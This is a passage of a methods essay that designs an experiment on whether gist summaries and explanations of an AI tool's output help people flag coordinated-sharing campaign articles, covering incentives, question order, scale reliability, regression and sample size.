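This design shows whether the gist helps, whether the explanation helps, and whether either adds anything to the other. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, the closest existing experiment, had no group that received both kinds of summary.

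Each text should have its own page so that software can record how long the page is open in the active window, which Gleaves and Broniatowski could not do. Time on a page is only a rough sign of reading, so the main analysis should compare all participants by assigned group, including those who skip the explanation. The calculation for readers should be an additional analysis.

### Many articles and a real stake

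With only three articles, as in the 2024 study, a result may depend on one odd headline. The new study could use a pool of 96 articles, half from campaigns, with each person judging 24. Researchers need to identify the campaign articles using evidence other than the tool's figures, such as platforms' records of who ran the accounts.

The tool should be wrong about a third of the articles. Each participant would see eight campaigns with suspicious figures, four campaigns with ordinary figures, eight ordinary articles with ordinary figures, and four ordinary articles with suspicious figures. The wrong figures should be as extreme as the right ones, or participants could spot them without understanding anything. The fact-checking experiment that Sun analyses took a similar precaution by varying the AI's certainty separately from whether it was right.

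Participants also need a way to notice the model's mistakes. The researchers could show a sample of the posts, so that participants can see when a high percentage comes from a few real people arguing with one another. If nothing on the screen distinguishes a wrong output from a right one, participants who follow the wrong one are relying too much on the model but not reasoning badly.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information to work out the best choice. Participants need to know the possible situations, how the information on the screen relates to those situations, which actions are available and how each action is scored. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flaws, only 10 met this standard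 in at least one condition.

In the sharing study, the researchers would tell participants that half the articles belong to campaigns and that the tool classifies two-thirds of the articles correctly. Participants would earn 10 cents for flagging a campaign article, lose 10 cents for flagging an ordinary one, and earn nothing for leaving an article alone, so flagging pays on average whenever an article is more likely than not to belong to a campaign. Someone who always followed the tool would flag eight campaign articles and four ordinary ones, and earn 40 cents. Someone who corrected all its mistakes would earn $1.20.

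How participants are paid can change the result. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), dynamic incentives reduced overreliance, while static ones led participants to pursue the reward at the expense of good decisions. The payments above are static, but a participant who flagged everything would earn nothing on average. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) recommends that researchers document how they designed their incentives, so that others can judge such effects.

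### Asking before or after the decision

An endorsement item states a gist, so everyone who answers it sees the gist, including groups that were not supposed to see it. Participants who answer before deciding may take from the item a meaning that they would not have found themselves. If they answer afterwards, they may choose the answer that justifies their decision.

Even a question that contains no new information can affect a decision. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, had students judge which of two squares contained more dots. Students were right 79.2% of the time when they only chose a side, 79.8% when they rated their confidence after choosing, and 71.3% when they chose a side and expressed their confidence in the same click ("definitely left", "maybe left" and so on). So a study should at least put the decision and the endorsement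 on separate screens.

In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (2019), the same researchers also found that the word "confident" in a rating was enough on its own to change people's performance, and that rephrasing the rating without it removed the effect. An item with the word "suspicious" might similarly make people more suspicious. According to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, ratings that change performance presumably direct attention to information people would otherwise ignore. In the sharing study, an item about the most active accounts could send participants back to the percentage.

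Asking people questions can also affect what they do later. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking people what they intended or expected to do increased the behaviour by about 0.24 standard deviations. A later meta-analysis, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found an effect of only 0.06 for health questionnaires. We can't infer from either figure how much an endorsement item would change a decision a few seconds later, so the study has to measure this.

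The researchers could leave out the endorsement items for the first 12 articles. For the last 12, a random third of the participants would answer the items before each decision, a third would answer them afterwards, and a third would never see them. The first 12 articles would give an estimate of the effects of the gist and the explanation that the items can't influence. In the last 12, any difference between participants who answer the items and those who don't would show the effect of asking. *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* recommends a similar control group for medical questionnaires, with an outcome that researchers can observe without asking anyone, as they can with a flag on an article.

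Varying the order is necessary because the "after" group is also influenced. Once people have answered the items for one article, they expect them for the next, so only their first decision in the second half comes before they know the questions.

### Writing the items

The researchers should collect the gists rather than invent them. They could ask 20 content moderators what they take each sample output to mean, and write items from the answers. Experts on online campaigns would then decide which of these gists are right, and more than one may be right for the same output.

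For an article with a share of 19%, against an average of 11%, the items might include these:

| Item | Use |
|---|---|
| "A few accounts did much more of the sharing than usual" | correct gist |
| "The sharing was spread across accounts about as evenly as usual" | the opposite of the correct gist |
| "Less than a fifth came from the busiest accounts, so no small group stood out" | plausible wrong gist |
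| "So much activity shows that readers found the article convincing" | plausible wrong gist |
| "An investigator should look at this article" | none, because it states the decision |

The third item is useful because 19% sounds low to someone who ignores the average. A participant who agrees with both the first and third items probably either hasn't formed a clear gist or is agreeing with everything.

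Items worded in opposite directions reveal such agreement, but people don't always answer them in opposite ways. In the 2024 experiment, participants rated two statements, that the system helped them to assess factual accuracy and that it did not. Consistent answers would correlate at close to −1, but these correlated at −.52. The two directions may measure different things. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski (2024) tested a widely used trust questionnaire with 1,485 people and found that the answers formed two groups, trust and distrust, instead of one. The researchers should therefore check that both directions give similar results before averaging them.

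A pilot can also test whether people answer an item independently of their decision. If the researchers raise the penalty for flagging an ordinary article from 10 cents to 30, flagging pays only when the chance of a campaign is above 75%, so people should flag less. The way the article spread has not changed, so people should agree just as much that a few accounts did much more of the sharing than usual. If agreement falls along with the number of flags, people are probably using the item to report their decision.

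### What else to measure, and how reliably

For the last 12 articles, participants who answer the endorsement items should also report the tool's percentage from memory, with the output hidden. They should do both at the same point, because a measure taken right before a decision has an advantage over one taken later.

After the last article, participants rate how well they can explain the tool's output and take a test of understanding. The test could follow Baer and colleagues' method, with participants seeing new patterns of sharing and predicting what the tool would report. They should also say what a few of the earlier outputs indicated, whether or not they believed them, so that rejecting a wrong output does not count as misreading it.

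The usual measure of a scale's reliability is Cronbach's alpha. If all the items vary equally, it is

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is their average correlation. The eight gist judgements in the 2024 experiment had an alpha of .80, which corresponds to an average correlation of about .33. Sixteen items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of .89, although no single item would be any better.

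A high alpha does not show that a scale measures only one thing. Suppose a scale has four items about concentrated sharing and four about bots. Items on the same topic correlate at .6, and items on different topics correlate at .2. Alpha for all eight items is .83, although someone could score high on one topic and low on the other.

A high alpha also does not show that a scale measures what its name suggests. Baer and colleagues collected five ratings, including one of how well people understood the AI. The ratings correlated with one another at .65 to .83, which implies an alpha of at least .90. But none of them had an average correlation with accuracy above .24 across the four groups.

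Alpha can even change with how the same answers are scored. Gleaves and Broniatowski asked participants to copy three figures from the tool, and found an alpha of .19 for the values and .94 when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The .19 is mostly a result of mixing units rather than a failure of measurement. One figure was a percentage, which varied far more than the other two (both logarithms) and so dominated the total. The pairwise correlations between the three sets of answers were .65, .43 and .39, which give an alpha of about .74 when the answers are put on a common scale.

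In the proposed study, the items also need to be reliable within each person. Differences in how suspicious a person finds each article predict which articles that person flags, and a scale can miss these differences even if it distinguishes generally suspicious people from trusting ones.

### Predicting each decision

Following the tool means flagging an article when its figures point to a campaign and leaving it alone when they don't. A logistic regression estimates how each measure changes the odds of following:

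log odds of following = *b*₀ + *b*₁ (output is right) + *b*₂ (endorsement) + *b*₃ (recall) + *b*₄ (gist shown) + *b*₅ (explanation shown) + *b*₆ (both shown) + person + article

Endorsement here means agreement with the correct gist of the output, whether or not the output is right about the article. If *b*₂ is 0.7, each extra point of endorsement doubles the odds, which would raise a 50% chance of following the output to 67%. Further terms should let the effects of the gist and the explanation differ between right and wrong outputs.

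The last two terms are random effects. They account for people who follow the tool almost every time and articles that look suspicious whatever the tool reports. Without these terms, the analysis would treat 24 decisions by one person as if they came from 24 people, and the results would look more certain than they are.

For each measure, the researchers should test how well the model predicts decisions that weren't used to fit it. The coefficients can't show which measure predicts best, because a point of endorsement and a percentage recalled correctly aren't comparable amounts. The researchers could divide the people and the articles into five sets each, fit the model without one set of each, and predict what the omitted people did with the omitted articles. Repeating this for all 25 combinations tests every decision once. If they left out only people, a measure could do well because it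 suited these particular articles.

A study can score each prediction by its squared error. If the statistical model gives someone a 70% chance of following the output and she follows it, the error is 0.3², or 0.09. If she doesn't, it is 0.7², or 0.49. Suppose the average error is 0.16 with all predictors included, 0.20 without endorsement, 0.165 without recall and 0.161 without the terms for the explanation. Endorsement would then have by far the largest incremental prediction.

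That result would still not be a fair comparison of endorsement and explanation, because endorsement is a response and an explanation is something people are shown. Researchers can use the study to make two fairer comparisons, one between the effects of showing the gist and showing the explanation, and the other between endorsement and people's scores on the test of understanding. For the second, they should use each person's average endorsement, because the test gives only one score per person and so can't predict which articles that person will flag.

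### Accuracy and agreement

The regression above predicts agreement with the tool, so the researchers need a second one that predicts whether the decision was correct. Endorsement could predict agreement much better than it predicts correctness. Suppose people who endorse the gist follow the tool 80% of the time and the others follow it 40% of the time, whether or not it is right. Because the tool is right about only two-thirds of the articles, the 40-point gap in agreement becomes a 13-point gap in accuracy.

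Spillner and colleagues found a pattern like this among participants with no AI experience. When the AI disagreed with their first choice and gave its reasons as text, they switched to its answer 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% of the time if it was wrong. The texts were persuasive but barely helped these participants tell good advice from bad.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on when people should rely on AI advice. Of these, 16 measured accuracy, 8 measured agreement with the AI and 8 measured how often people switched to its answer. The review points out that neither agreement nor switching shows whether relying on the AI was appropriate. In 20 of the experiments, people decided once on their own and again after seeing the advice, which shows whether the advice changed each decision. The sharing study can omit the first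 decision because it compares randomly assigned groups, not each person's decisions with and without advice. Asking for a first decision might also make people more critical of the tool.

A gain in accuracy is easier to interpret when we know how large it could have been. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) compares the accuracy that an explanation adds with the most it could add for someone who used it perfectly. Suppose people are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 72% with it. That gain is substantial if a perfect user could reach 75%, but if a perfect user could reach 95%, people are missing most of what the explanation offers.

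### What random assignment does not show

Because the researchers randomly choose who sees the gist, they can conclude that it caused any difference in decisions between the groups, but not that it did so by getting people to endorse it. Suppose showing the gist raises endorsement from 50% to 70% and correct decisions from 60% to 65%. Perhaps people accepted the gist and acted on it. Or reading it may have made them look harder at the posts, and what they found may have led them both to agree with the gist and to decide correctly.

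The analysis of understanding and trust by Truss and colleagues had the same weakness. Researchers can get somewhat better evidence of whether endorsement affects decisions by changing endorsement in another way. For example, they could randomly vary whether each percentage appears next to the average for all articles or the average for widely shared articles. If those averages are 11% and 18%, a share of 19% looks high next to the first and ordinary next to the second, though both averages are true. If decisions change in proportion to endorsement with both methods, endorsement is more likely to be the cause. This would not be certain, because a different average might also affect decisions in other ways.

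### How many people?

A study can start from the 2024 experiment to estimate how many people it needs. The interaction between tutorial and link in that experiment had a partial eta squared of .04, which gives *f*² = .04 / (1 − .04), or about .042. With two tutorials and three links, the interaction has (2 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 2 degrees of freedom. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size at the usual 5% level, the number of people times *f*² has to be about 9.6, so the study needs about 230 people. If the true partial eta squared is half as large, .02, it needs about 470.

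The larger number is the safer choice. Small experiments tend to reach significance when chance exaggerates the effect, and the 2024 result was significant by a modest margin (p = .03). If the true effect was half the estimate, an experiment with 205 people had just over a 40% chance of detecting it.

The calculation assumes that each person rates one article. In the new study, each person makes 24 yes-or-no decisions, which adds information, though less than 24 separate people would. The researchers should therefore treat 470 as a rough guide and simulate the whole design before choosing a sample size.

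Testing whether the gist helps less when people also have an explanation would take many more people than testing whether it helps on average. Suppose the gist improves accuracy by 10 points without an explanation and by 5 points with one. The average benefit is 7.5 points, while the difference between the two benefits is 5 points and has twice the standard error. Detecting that difference would therefore take about nine times as many people as detecting the average benefit. Unless the study is very large, the researchers should treat this interaction as exploratory.

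Researchers should also decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter. Baer and colleagues set a margin of 10 percentage points, so they could separate results that ruled out a larger drop in accuracy from results that were inconclusive. Without such a margin, readers could easily mistake a study's failure to detect a benefit from explanations for evidence that explanations have no benefit.

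The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants, so a study with 470 would be large but not unusual. Recruiting the right people may be harder, since 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople or online workers. If the first sharing study also uses online workers, a smaller one with content moderators should follow, because moderators may already have a gist that online workers need to read.

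### What the results would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Showing the gist improves accuracy, and endorsement improves prediction for new people and articles | The gist is worth showing and endorsement is worth measuring, though endorsement may not be how the gist works |
| Endorsement predicts decisions well, but showing the gist changes nothing | People reach the gist without help, or agree with whatever fits their decision |
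| Showing the gist improves accuracy, but endorsement predicts little | The items miss the gist that people use, or the gist works by directing attention |
| Showing the gist increases agreement with right and wrong outputs equally | The gist persuades people but does not improve discernment |
| The explanation improves accuracy and the gist does not | People need to know how the tool works to catch its mistakes |
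| The test of understanding predicts accuracy, and endorsement adds nothing to it | Understanding matters more than agreement for deciding correctly, even if endorsement predicts agreement with the tool |
| Endorsement predicts decisions only when people answer the items first | The items probably supply the gist or commit people to an answer |
| Endorsement predicts decisions only when people answer the items afterwards | People probably adjust their answers to fit what they decided |
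| Neither text has a detectable effect, and the confidence intervals exclude any benefit large enough to matter | Neither text is worth adding to this tool for these users |
| Neither text has a detectable effect, but the confidence intervals include a worthwhile benefit | The study was too small to answer the question |
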